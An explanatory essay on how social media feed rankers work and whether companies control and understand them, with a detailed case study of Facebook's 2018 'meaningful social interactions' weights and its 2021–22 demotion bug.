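# Are social media recommendation algorithms beyond their makers' control and understanding?

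## What the claim says, and how a feed algorithm works

A feed algorithm is the set of programs that selects and orders what people see when they open a social media app. Engineers also call it a recommender system, a term that also covers Netflix's film suggestions and Amazon's product suggestions. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, LinkedIn and X (formerly Twitter) all run one. The older chronological feed lists posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Platforms moved away from it in the 2010s, partly because people followed more accounts than they could keep up with. By 2016, Instagram users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds, according to a company figure that the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2023) cites in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. Platforms have since gone from ranking friends' posts to choosing among everything on the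 platform, and TikTok's main page hardly depends on whom a user follows.

Critics say that the companies running recommendation algorithms cannot steer them and barely know what they do to users or society. People who have built or studied feeds accept some of this and flatly reject the rest, often because they are talking about different things.

### The claim and its parts

The best-known version of the claim comes from the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, in *We're Building a Dystopia Just to Make People Click on Ads*, a 2017 TED talk. She first described an advertising system that learns from past sales who is likely to buy a ticket to Las Vegas. It might learn to pick out people with bipolar disorder who are about to enter a manic phase, when some of them overspend, and the seller would not know. She said that looking inside would not help, because the system is a table of numbers with perhaps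 millions of rows, and that "we're growing intelligence that we don't truly understand". She then turned to feeds. After she watched some of Donald Trump's rallies on YouTube, the site began to play her white supremacist videos. After a video on vegetarianism, it offered one on being vegan. Her explanation, which she called a guess, was that the software had found that more extreme material kept people watching.

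Poynter (2017), the news site of a journalism institute, presented the passage about giant tables as a remark on the people behind Facebook's algorithms and left out the airline tickets. In the same article, the programmer Maciej Ceglowski called machine learning "simple but inscrutable, even to the programmers who build it". Charlie Warzel went further in BuzzFeed News' *Mark Zuckerberg Can't Stop You From Reading This*, writing that Facebook "doesn't fully understand or control" its own system at scale. His evidence was Zuckerberg's admission that the company could not stop all interference in elections, but that admission concerns hostile outsiders at least as much as ranking.

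"Uncontrollable" can mean that a company lacks control over exposure or that it lacks control over effects. A company controls exposure if it can change what the feed shows in the way it intends, such as by reducing the number of videos people see from strangers. It controls effects if it can change the feed to produce or prevent a particular change in users or society, such as teenagers sleeping longer or voters becoming less hostile to one another. A company could have nearly complete control over exposure and almost none over effects.

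"Barely understood" is even vaguer, because it could refer to any of four things. The first is the code, which engineers wrote and can read. The second is the trained model, a mass of numbers that software rather than engineers derived from users' past behaviour. The other two are the feed's effects on a person who uses it and on a society in which nearly everyone does. Tufekci's airline example is about the trained model, but her worry about public debate is about the effects on society, and even a perfect understanding of the model would not settle it.

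### How a post reaches the screen

*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the feed that LinkedIn runs for its 1.2 billion members. The feed has the same stages as those of most large platforms.

A feed algorithm begins with candidate selection. No computer can evaluate every post for every user in the few hundred milliseconds available, so programs that need little computation first narrow the pool to a few hundred posts. This stage gets little public attention, but a post that fails it cannot appear, however high it would have ranked.

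A second model, which needs more computation, then predicts engagement, meaning measurable actions such as watching, liking, commenting on or sharing a post. It estimates the probability of each action for each candidate post. LinkedIn's model estimates, among other things, the chances that a member will like, comment on or share a post, or pause on it for more than a set number of seconds (a "long dwell"). Narayanan explains that such predictions are essentially based on how similar users responded to similar posts. The predictions are rough, but they are useful in aggregate, over millions of users. On most platforms, people engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, and on TikTok with a little over 5%.

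The system next turns the separate probabilities into a single number, because a feed needs an order:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a comment × probability of a comment) + (weight of a share × probability of a share) + …

The ranking weights are ordinary numbers that people choose. An invented example shows how much hangs on them. Let a like count 1, a comment 10 and a share 20. Post A has a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a comment and a 0.5% chance of a share, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.30. Post B is less likeable but more provoking, with chances of 4%, 3% and 0.4%, and it scores 0.04 + 0.30 + 0.08 = 0.42. B goes first. Now cut the weight of a comment from 10 to 2. A scores 0.22, B scores 0.18, and the order flips, although the model's predictions about the user have not changed at all. (Facebook's actual weights, and what came of them, are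 a story of their own.)

Meta still ranks this way. *Baseline and Incremental* (2026), a paper on Instagram's feed, describes the ranker's "value model" as a weighted sum of engagement predictions. Because some people like almost everything they see, a high predicted chance of a like is weak evidence about the particular post. Meta's engineers therefore kept the raw prediction and added a second term for how much the predicted engagement exceeds what that viewer, item or request would have produced anyway. Each such term has its own weight, which Meta sets.

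After scoring posts, the platform makes final adjustments. Hand-written rules stop one author from filling the screen, keep certain posts away from certain advertisements, or promote a new feature. The platform can also demote a post, which lowers its rank without removing it, but the effect is less predictable than it seems. Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network of users who reshare what they see. Lowering each user's chance of seeing the post by 10% barely changed its reach, but lowering it by 20% cut its reach to a tenth. His model is deliberately simple and the exact figures are not meaningful, but the abrupt drop is typical of anything that spreads from person to person.

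The system then learns from how users respond. LinkedIn updates its ranking model every day on the newest behaviour, which creates a feedback loop, because the feed shapes what people do and the model is then retrained on what they did. This loop can limit how much a system improves. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, says that a model trained only on videos users have already seen is learning from the previous system's choices, and cannot do better than that system without some further kind of training.

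People therefore choose which actions to predict, how long a "long dwell" is, what the weights are and which rules come last. They also choose the training data. LinkedIn, for example, discards nine in ten of the posts that drew no click before it trains the model. People do not write the content of the prediction model, including which users count as similar and which features of a post matter to whom. They used to write more of the system by hand. In 2010 Facebook's formula, EdgeRank, multiplied a hand-written measure of closeness between two users by a hand-set weight for the type of post, and marked down older items. The weights meant that a photo could outrank plain text. An engineer could explain any result. By 2018, according to Narayanan's reconstruction from leaked documents, Facebook had dropped the weights for photos and text, and a model learned such preferences for each user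 separately.

### Larger models since 2025

Some newer rankers learn more from a user's history and rely less on inputs that engineers build by hand. LinkedIn's new ranker is a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. It takes in the last 1,000 posts a member saw, each followed by what the member did about it, and it let the engineers drop about 80% of the hand-built inputs that the old model needed. In tests, time spent on the feed rose by 2.10%, and likes, comments and reshares rose by 3.52%. The engineers had to keep some inputs, such as a post's current popularity, which a member's history doesn't contain. Meta has taken a similar approach with longer histories. *SlimPer* (2026) reports that the models for all Instagram traffic take in 4,000 to 5,000 events from a user's past, and that later versions take in more than 10,000.

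Using fewer human-named inputs and more raw history probably makes the trained model harder to interpret, but it doesn't by itself remove the controls people can adjust. LinkedIn still combines its transformer's predictions in a weighted formula. *TGR* (2026), from the Chinese company Tencent, describes a ranker with the same design that still scores each item, although Tencent's stated aim is a single model that decides the whole list. *LIGE-GR* (2026) compares ways of composing whole lists of videos on Reels, Instagram's video page, while holding the weights inside each video's score fixed.

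Kuaishou has gone furthest with its OneRec system, which represents each video by a short code of three symbols and generates the codes of the videos to show, much as a language model generates words. By June 2025 it handled about a quarter of requests on the company's main apps. Its engineers call tuning weights by hand inaccurate and impersonal, so they trained a neural network to produce one "preference score" for each user and video. They use that score as the reward when they train the generator. The preference network's own training formula still contains a weight for each kind of engagement, and the engineers adjust those weights to favour one goal or another. Changing a weight in the older formula can reorder the feed at once, whereas a change here affects the feed only through the training of two models.

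The same report is unusually frank about the older design's problems. Kuaishou's feed served hundreds of competing goals, from users, creators and the business, and different teams intervened at different stages. This led to "a recurring cycle of unexpected problems emerging alternately", which engineers met with one patch after another. They were presenting a replacement, so they had a strong incentive to criticize the old system. But they had run a very large feed, and their account sounds more like an organization struggling to coordinate its teams and goals than a machine out of control.

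Most platforms have not gone as far as Kuaishou. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists generative systems at Taobao, JD, Pinterest and elsewhere that only supply candidates to a separate ranker. Kuaishou's own system did best in a similar role. When it showed its top picks directly, people spent about as much time in the app as they did with the old pipeline (+0.01%). The reported gain of 0.54% appeared only when a second model chose among 512 candidates.

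Chen and colleagues also found a side effect that developers had largely missed. Many teams finish training these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for naming the item a user chose next and penalizes its other suggestions. On five sets of Amazon shopping data, this improved accuracy within the first few results but made the longer list worse. On office products, the share of cases in which the right item was among the top 500 fell from 52.8% to 47.7%. The method had penalized plausible items that the user had not happened to pick. Developers usually checked only the top ten or so results, which had improved. Experts did not fully understand what a standard step did to their own models until researchers measured further down the list, traced the cause and largely fixed the problem with one extra term in the training formula.

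### Four conditions of control

Engineers who build controllers for aircraft or factories have a checklist: a controller needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a model of that process, and a way to measure the result. *Engineering a Safer Recommender System* (Liu and Dean, 2022) takes this checklist from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby and the safety engineer Nancy Leveson and applies it to feeds.

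A thermostat's goal is a number, say 20 degrees, perhaps with a ceiling for safety. A feed's goal of more clicks is just as definite, but Liu and Dean see trouble in defining its safety goal. A company may want its recommendations not to make anyone more depressed, but no regulation or agreed definition establishes what counts as an accident for a feed, the way a collision does for a car.

A company can change what appears in a feed by adjusting its weights, rules and demotions. The effect on users themselves is less certain, because friends, work and other apps also influence them.

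The thermostat's model needs to cover only the fact that heat warms the room, and roughly how fast. A feed's prediction model is good enough to win clicks, but nobody has a comparable model of how a person's mood or opinions develop over months of posts, and one can't be derived from physics. Creators also react to the feed by making whatever it rewards, and users may change too. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that a system trained to win clicks could do so by shifting people's preferences. Liu and Dean class Facebook's troubles after its 2018 ranking change as a failure to foresee how people would respond.

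Controlling a feed requires measuring its effects, but feeds record behaviour in great detail and states of mind hardly at all. Liu and Dean's example is YouTube Kids, an app on which violent and sexual videos reached small children. The company relied on viewers to flag bad material or stop watching it. Small children do neither reliably, so the data gave little warning. YouTube later switched to creators it had approved in advance, in effect giving up on that measurement and controlling who could supply videos instead.

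Liu and Dean treat the software as the controller and the user as the process it controls, though they say they are not endorsing mind control. The charge against the companies concerns a second, outer loop, in which managers and engineers are the controllers and the process is the software together with its billions of users. The inner loop can work very well while the outer one fails. A company that wants clicks has excellent control of a feed that gets better every month at winning them, but its control is poor if it wanted something else and had no way to write that down.

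### What an A/B test can detect

In the outer loop, the company measures the effect of a change mainly through A/B tests. It gives the changed feed to a randomly chosen group of users, leaves the rest alone, and compares the two groups. Because the groups are random, a difference between them that is too large to be luck must come from the change. Meta's list experiment on Reels gave each new version to about 3% of users for seven days. Kuaishou tested OneRec on 5% of traffic for a week.

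A week-long test can show whether people watch more, but it reveals little about whether they will be glad of it in a year. To measure long-term effects, companies sometimes keep a holdout group, users who stay on an old or unranked version for a long time as a comparison. Facebook, for example, found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. But a platform makes many changes in a year, and Narayanan observes that it can feasibly test only a few of them for that long.

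A longer test doesn't fix the other weakness, which statisticians call interference. The comparison assumes that what happens to one group doesn't affect the other, which is often false on a social network. Suppose a new feed favours angry posts and 1% of users receive it. Publishers have no reason to write angrier posts, since 99% of their audience still has the old feed, so the new feed looks harmless in the test. Once everyone has the new feed, publishers start writing angrier posts to suit it.

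A little algebra shows what goes missing. Let a user's wellbeing be

y = a + b·t + c·p

where t is 1 for users with the new feed and 0 for the others, and p is the share of all users who have it. Then b is the effect of having the new feed oneself, and c is the effect of living among people who have it. In the test, the first group averages a + b + c·p and the second a + c·p. Subtract, and only b remains. Launching the feed to everyone, however, changes each person's wellbeing by b + c. If b is +2 and c is −5, the test reports a gain of 2 and the launch brings a loss of 3. A harm that falls on everybody alike, such as damage to elections or to trust in science, sits entirely in c.

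Narayanan concludes that measuring such harms this way is impossible even in theory. This is true of tests that randomise individuals, but a company can instead randomise whole regions or clusters of friends and measure whatever part of c stays within them. There are not enough comparable countries to do this for the health of a democracy. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), a survey whose authors include staff of Meta, Google and Spotify, lists the causal effects of recommenders and optimising for long-term outcomes among the open problems. It also says that a feed's influence is hard to separate from what users create, seek out and share across several platforms at once.

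### What the experts dispute

Narayanan and Tufekci seem to contradict each other, but they are mostly discussing different things. When Narayanan writes that social media algorithms are "simple to understand", he means their goal, their inputs and their general method of prediction, and the engineers' own papers support him. He compares the algorithms to cars, which anyone can learn about even though the maker keeps some details secret. He considers the secrecy a real but separate problem. Tufekci is concerned with what a particular trained model has learned about particular people, and Narayanan's essay supports her on this. He describes a technique, made famous by a Netflix competition, in which software works out hidden attributes that explain who likes which film. These attributes are just numbered columns, without labels such as "funny" or "romantic". Black viewers of Netflix later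 complained that the site seemed to choose thumbnail pictures by race, and the company replied that it does not ask for anyone's race. Narayanan points out that they could both be right, since viewing habits carry enough information for a model to reconstruct something close to race without anyone intending it. This makes Tufekci's invented Las Vegas example plausible.

He is more pessimistic about control than his remarks on simplicity suggest. He thinks engineers have "very little" control over the effects of their algorithms, though he calls the question debatable. This is partly because they have only a handful of numbers to adjust in a vast system of people and software, and partly because they chose to have so few. He argues that engineers prefer to stay neutral between kinds of content and trust the data to show what users want, so they avoid deciding what should do well on the platform,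 as newspaper editors do every day. If he is right, a company could recover some control by making that decision and accepting the blame for it, though how much is less clear. The company would then have a goal, but it would be just as unsure how a year of the new feed affects its readers.

In *The Myth of "The Algorithm"* (2023), Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich, who both formerly worked at Twitter, object to speaking of a single algorithm. They write that a platform contains ranking models, models that suggest accounts to follow, search, classifiers that detect abuse, and business rules, all of which feed into one another. If the platform suggests different accounts, people follow different accounts, which changes the ranking model's inputs. "The algorithm" is therefore the entire system, which may treat people unfairly even if an inspector finds each part fair.

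Their argument also undercuts a popular way of measuring what a feed does. Researchers often measure amplification, which is how much more reach some content gets in the ranked feed than in a comparison feed, usually the chronological one. But people often found the accounts they follow through the platform's own suggestions, so the chronological feed can also reflect the algorithm's bias. Lum and Lazovich simulated 100 interchangeable accounts and let the ranking favour some of them. When the earlier rankings had been fair, a strong bias showed up clearly, with the favoured accounts getting about four times the reach they had in the chronological feed. When the ranking had been biased from the start, measured amplification vanished, because users had already followed the favoured accounts in greater numbers and the chronological feed was just as unequal as the ranked one. The simulation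 cannot show how large this error is on a real platform, but it does show that a heavily biased system can have no measured amplification. Lum and Lazovich would rather measure directly how many people see harmful material and how unequally reach is spread.

Elisa Celis, a data scientist at Yale, bluntly rejects the idea of runaway algorithms in PBS's *Radical ideas spread through social media. Are the algorithms to blame?* (2019). "These things aren't malicious, and they're not out of control," she says, though she adds that small pieces of machinery are affecting billions of people. As she sees it, the companies are optimising the numbers they chose to optimise, and they could choose differently. Her group was working on limits to personalisation, so that someone whose feed had drifted entirely to one political side would occasionally get a more moderate article. It is believable that companies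 could control exposure this way, since such a rule is easy to add to the last stage of any feed. She and her colleagues could not guarantee that anyone would read the moderate article or think differently afterwards.

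## Facebook's 2018 ranking change and its 2021–22 ranking fault

In January 2018 Facebook began ranking its News Feed, the list of posts on the app's main page, by a new measure, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). The change was supposed to bring friends and families closer. Fifteen months later, two of the company's researchers reported that European political parties had turned to attacking their opponents because attacks now reached more people.

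Outsiders know more about this change than about most because Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave internal documents to Congress and the US securities regulator in 2021. But in Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former member of Facebook's integrity staff, which tries to limit harmful content, warned that most of the documents are posts and comment threads from the company's internal network. Anyone could write there about anything, and with the names blacked out it is hard to tell an engineer in charge of a launch from someone procrastinating. Records of launches, weights and meetings are more reliable than comments on a colleague's post.

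### The public aim and the private one

Facebook said the 2018 change was meant to improve users' well-being. Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that the ranking would now favour posts that start conversations between people. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said he was changing his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to "helping you have more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). He cited research suggesting that passively watching video was worse for people than interacting with one another, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook after the change.

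Facebook's private aim was to stop a decline in user activity, as Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz found in memos and training videos for their 2021 Wall Street Journal article, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Likes, comments and reshares had all fallen through 2017. "Original broadcast" posts, such as a paragraph and photo about the death of a dog, had been falling for years. Managers feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook. The company decided to overhaul its central product without knowing what had caused the decline. A data scientist who looked back in 2020 wrote that the teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", although they came to suspect that professional video was part of the problem.

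Both motives may have been sincere. In one training video, an employee said that Facebook had an "ethical duty" not to turn its users into zombies, and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. But counting comments measures the public aim only if comments are assumed to be a sign of it, whereas it measures the private aim directly. Strangers insulting each other produce comments just as old friends catching up do. According to Brad Parscale, who had run Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, Facebook executives gave yet another purpose to Republican politicians who complained in June 2018, telling them that the changes were meant to counter misinformation.

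### Thirty points for a comment

Facebook's engineers had little more than a month to turn "meaningful" into numbers. They explained their method in an internal note dated 21 December 2017, which Rachel Metz described in her CNN article *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful, and learned that who responded mattered more than how. Many people placed little value on having a post reshared, because they saw resharing as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's own friends. The team also studied experiments that had given some posts slightly more likes and others slightly more comments, and used them to predict how many more posts people would write after getting each kind of response.

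That prediction ties the points to the private aim, because part of the scale reflected how well each response got people posting again. Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a research organisation, pointed out that the note did not mention asking people about the content of the posts and comments, which is where one would expect to learn whether a conversation had been worth having.

For the first half of 2018 the scale was as follows.

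| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare with no text added | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

"Significant" meant having about five or more different words. A message or reshare also counted as significant if it contained a photo or video. Facebook could then multiply the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

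Published accounts disagree about the reshare. Narayanan puts it at 30 times a like, without distinguishing one kind from another. Metz and the Journal both give 5 points for a plain reshare and 30 for one with something substantial added, and Metz quotes the definition from the note itself, so the split is almost certainly right. (The Journal also lists event replies at 30 points where the note has 15, but nothing important hangs on that.)

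The ranker used these points as its weights. Suppose a viewer has a 0.20 chance of liking post A, a 0.01 chance of commenting on it and a 0.005 chance of resharing it. Post B is divisive, and the chances are 0.05, 0.04 and 0.02. With the 2018 points for significant comments and reshares, the scores are:

A = (1 × 0.20) + (30 × 0.01) + (30 × 0.005) = 0.65

B = (1 × 0.05) + (30 × 0.04) + (30 × 0.02) = 1.85

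The same two posts come out differently under other weights.

| Points for a like, a comment and a reshare | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 (likes alone) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 1, 30, 30 (significant reshares, 2018) | 0.65 | 1.85 |
| 1, 30, 5 (plain reshares, 2018) | 0.53 | 1.35 |
| 1, 30, 1.5 (reshare weight cut) | 0.51 | 1.28 |

The last row matters because Facebook did cut the reshare weight to 1.5 in 2020, after linking reshares to misinformation. The cut barely affects post B. With reshares at 1.5, A overtakes B only if a comment is worth less than 4.25 points, and Narayanan reports that Facebook kept the weight for comments far above all the others. He suspects that the repair also backfired, by favouring posts that bait people into commenting, and quotes a former social media producer on Fox News's practice of posting divisive material to collect comments. He acknowledges that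 he has no data on what happened after the cut, but the arithmetic supports his suspicion.

If post A comes from a close friend and post B from a stranger, A keeps its full score while the discount for strangers cuts B's from 1.85 to 0.56, so A ranks first, as Mosseri had promised. But the discount doesn't affect the order of posts from two equally distant sources, such as two newspapers or two political parties, so the divisive post ranks first. B can also reach the viewer through a friend who has reshared it.

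### What Facebook got right, and what it found

The change went much as planned commercially. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had said it would. Tests in August 2018 indicated that the new ranking had slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. But in a November 2019 note among Metz's documents, Facebook researchers credited MSI with more time spent looking at the News Feed during 2018, along with more interactions and revenue. Both accounts could be true, since the News Feed is only part of Facebook and the figures may come from different tests, but nobody outside the company can check without the test results.

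Publishers lost readers, as Facebook had warned they might. Traffic fell 13% at BuzzFeed and 46% at the right-wing site Breitbart in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months, according to the data firm Comscore. Users also benefited from the change. According to one memo, they found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, and those posts were more trustworthy.

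The company also noticed quickly when the change hurt its business. By April 2018 it had found that MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook daily on Android phones. It responded by relying less on MSI there and recommending more video. By the end of September, within nine months of the launch, it had identified 11 countries for a similar mix. Facebook could therefore measure an unwanted effect, trace it to the ranking, and adjust the ranking by country, which makes its slower response to angry politics harder to attribute to a lack of control.

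That summer, repeated surveys showed that many users thought their feeds had got worse. In the autumn Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed a senior Facebook official about a BuzzFeed post on things that almost all white people are guilty of saying. It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while the company's videos and its articles on self-care and animals did poorly. His staff, he wrote, felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". Peretti had an interest in complaining, since BuzzFeed had lost traffic under the new ranking, but a Facebook researcher who looked into it that November found a pattern consistent with his account. Posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when their comments were more negative, and the same held for 13 other popular publishers and sites. This correlation doesn't show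 that the ranking was the cause, because a heated subject might attract both clicks and insults under any ranking. Either way, a publisher watching its own numbers would have learned that posts that made people angry got more clicks.

The best-known finding dates from April 2019, when two Facebook researchers wrote up what political parties had told the company. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, and it explicitly blamed the ranking change. Parties in Spain said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement and that they felt trapped in negative campaigning. The researchers had heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

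The Polish figure is weak evidence because it is one unnamed party's estimate of its own behaviour, and a party that has turned nasty would rather blame Facebook than itself. An outside count from Spain doesn't help much. The firm Constella Intelligence found a 43% rise in insults and threats on public political pages over 15 months, but those months followed the clashes over Catalan independence in the autumn of 2017, which would have raised tempers under any ranking. No country kept the old ranking for comparison. Still, parties in several countries and publishers in the United States independently described the same incentive, and the points table shows why it would exist. It is fairly safe to conclude that the change rewarded provocation and that some professionals responded. These documents don't show whether it made Polish or Spanish voters more hostile to one another.

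Facebook's tests before the launch could hardly have caught the problem. The company tried three strengths of the new scale on some of its users, as it normally does, but because of interference, none of those tests could show how politicians would respond once everyone had the new ranking. Ethan Zuckerman, a media scholar at the University of Massachusetts, told Metz that a change like this would need "thousands of different ways of testing it", because it rewires the whole network. But more tests of the same kind would not have been enough. Someone would have had to ask publishers and parties what they planned to do, or try the new ranking on a whole country first.

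### The fixes Facebook made and the ones it refused

Facebook's researchers soon found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares. In April 2019 one data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", where the viewer is neither a friend nor a follower of the original poster. The researchers later focused on a part of the ranking called downstream MSI. Besides the viewer's own likely response, it counted what other people would probably do after the viewer reshared a post. A rumour could therefore rank high in someone's feed because their friends, and those friends' friends, were likely to share or argue about it.

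In early tests, weakening this term for posts on civic matters and health reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those two categories in the spring of 2020. The integrity team wanted to go further, and Anna Stepanov, who led the work, put several proposals to Zuckerberg. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad", she wrote to colleagues that April in an account of the meeting. He was willing to test the idea, but Facebook would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact", meaning a noticeable loss of the interactions that the 2018 points counted, which Facebook had originally used as a stand-in for well-being.

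Limiting the change to civic and health posts had a practical drawback, because software had to recognise those posts first. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, a later internal note by the Facebook staff responsible for countries at risk of violence, explained that the program for spotting civic posts missed many of them in those countries. The staff planned a month-long test on 4% of users, a quarter of them a control group, in most of the countries they considered most at risk. For one group, Facebook would remove the downstream sharing term for all posts. A second group would see fewer reshares from two or more steps down the chain, and for a third, Facebook would slow down anything that was moving quickly from person to person. None of these measures required judging what a post said or software that could read its language. The staff wrote that limits on long chains had already reduced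 inflammatory content in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, so Facebook had tools that changed exposure in the intended direction. The test would also track MSI and the number of visits to the app, so the effect on engagement remained part of the decision.

The clearest case of delay is the "angry" button, whose history Merrill and Oremus (2021) traced for the Washington Post in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. In 2017, before MSI, Facebook had made every reaction emoji worth five likes to encourage people to use them. A staff member warned early on that favouring "controversial" posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied, "It's possible." In 2018 the company cut all the emoji to four points. By 2019 its data scientists had confirmed that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and on toxic or low-quality political posts. That July, colleagues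 proposed reducing the weights of the riskier emoji, but somebody stopped the plan at the last minute because it meant treating some emotions differently from others. The idea was raised again later that year and also failed.

In 2020 Facebook cut all reactions to 1.5 points, and that September it cut the angry one to zero. Metz found a July planning document showing that the team had asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public. After the change, company data scientists found that users were seeing less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were as active on Facebook as before. It is not very surprising that activity held steady, because angry reactions were a small share of the total. According to a 2020 document, users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes and 11 billion "love" reactions. Even at five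 points each, angry reactions came to about 2 billion points in a total well above 100 billion, though they could count for a great deal on a particular inflammatory post.

Narayanan writes that in early 2021 Facebook trained a model on survey answers to recognise posts that users considered "bad for the world". The first version suppressed such posts, but people opened the app less often, so the company used a weaker one.

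### Ignorance or choice

James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told the Journal that the platform had grown too complex for the company to understand how the change might backfire. His explanation is mostly convincing for 2018. The engineers had been given weeks, their tests could not measure how parties would respond, and they were trying to reverse a decline whose cause nobody had established. They did have some warning from the remark about controversial posts, and they had learned from their own survey that people cared little about being reshared. Facebook also knew that posters respond to weights, since it regularly set high ones for new features it wanted people to adopt. Live video at one point counted up to 600 times, which the company capped at 60 after the Capitol riot of January 2021.

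Ignorance explains much less from 2019 onwards. By then staff had identified the problem and the terms in the formula that made it worse, and they had tested remedies for some of those terms. In a December 2019 report quoted by CBS News, a Facebook researcher wrote that many things that generate engagement "leave users divided and depressed", and that the company had ignored users' stated wishes about what to see for "business reasons". That is one employee's view of other people's motives. Stepanov's account of her meeting is better evidence because she was reporting a decision to the people who had to carry it out.

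The company rejected this reading. Nick Clegg (2021), its head of global affairs, wrote in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* that it was "just plain false" that Facebook systematically ignored inconvenient research. He argued that some proposed fixes have trade-offs worse than the problem, and that a firm that didn't care would not do the research at all. His defence holds for the civic and health change, which Facebook did make on its researchers' advice. But the trade-off Stepanov recorded was a loss of interactions, and Clegg did not explain why avoiding that loss should matter more than reducing false content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of the ranking, responded more mildly, saying that any optimisation gets exploited in some ways, which is why Facebook has an integrity team.

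In *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*, Zuckerberg denied that the company puts profit before well-being. As proof, he cited the 2018 change, which Facebook made knowing that people would spend less time on the site. He had published that forecast in advance, but it leaves out the comments and daily visits that his managers hoped to gain. He also observed that polarisation had risen in the United States while staying flat or falling in many countries that use social media just as heavily. Andy Stone, a spokesman, similarly told the Journal that American partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Both are reasonable answers to the claim that a ranking formula divided America, but they don't address the narrower finding that this formula rewarded parties and publishers for being more negative.

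In August 2021, nearly a year and a half after the Stepanov meeting, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely users were to comment on or share political posts. Backstrom explained that for sensitive subjects the drawbacks of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits. There was little doubt by then that the company could change what users saw. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that changes to the ranking made news less visible on Facebook over the following years.

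Nobody outside Meta can repeat the sum with today's numbers. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description last updated in June 2026, the system scores about 500 posts for each user. The description lists many of the predictions involved, such as the chance that someone will scroll past a post or click "Show more", but gives no weights.

### The demotions that stopped working

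The MSI formula ranked posts according to its weights. Facebook has also had a more basic problem, in which its software failed to carry out an instruction. In 2019, according to Merrill and Oremus, a data scientist discovered that ranking scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as high as a billion. Facebook could demote a suspect post by halving its score, but half a billion was still enough to put a post at the top of the feed. Demotion therefore could not move the highest-scoring posts. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working".

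A larger failure began in October 2021, when engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. The system was supposed to demote posts from accounts that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading falsehoods, but it was distributing them instead, increasing views by as much as 30% worldwide. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022) described the failure, based on an internal report. The engineers could not find the cause, and the surge subsided after a few weeks but returned several times until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. During that period, the system also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media, which Facebook had just promised to stop recommending because of the invasion of Ukraine. The bug dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021.

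In the internal report, the engineers called this a "massive ranking failure" that had exposed up to half of all News Feed views to possible "integrity risks". Joe Osborne, a Meta spokesman, confirmed the bug but disputed its size. He told The Verge that the company had detected inconsistencies on five occasions, which coincided with "small, temporary increases to internal metrics". In a statement that TechHQ carried, he said the story had "vastly overstated" the bug, which affected only a very small number of views. He added that most posts are not candidates for demotion and that fact-checking labels and removals had kept working.

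The two descriptions could both be true. Half of all views may have passed through a system whose demotions were unreliable, while only a small fraction of those views were of posts it should have demoted. If such posts normally made up one view in a thousand (an invented figure), a 30% rise would bring them to 1.3 in a thousand, which is still a very large number of views on a service with billions of users. Osborne's assurance that there was no "long-term" effect on the company's metrics is also weaker than it looks, because a temporary surge would not change long-term averages, whatever people saw during it. Meta published no figures that would settle the question, as Jacob Carpenter (2022) complained in *Another Facebook mishap proves it’s too big to manage*.

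The bug probably let only some posts escape demotion. If it had switched demotion off completely for those accounts, the 30% rise would mean that demotion normally removes only about 23% of their views, which is not much for a tool that Facebook has promoted for years as a way to improve the feed. Facebook had published a list of the kinds of content it demotes, but not how much it demotes them.

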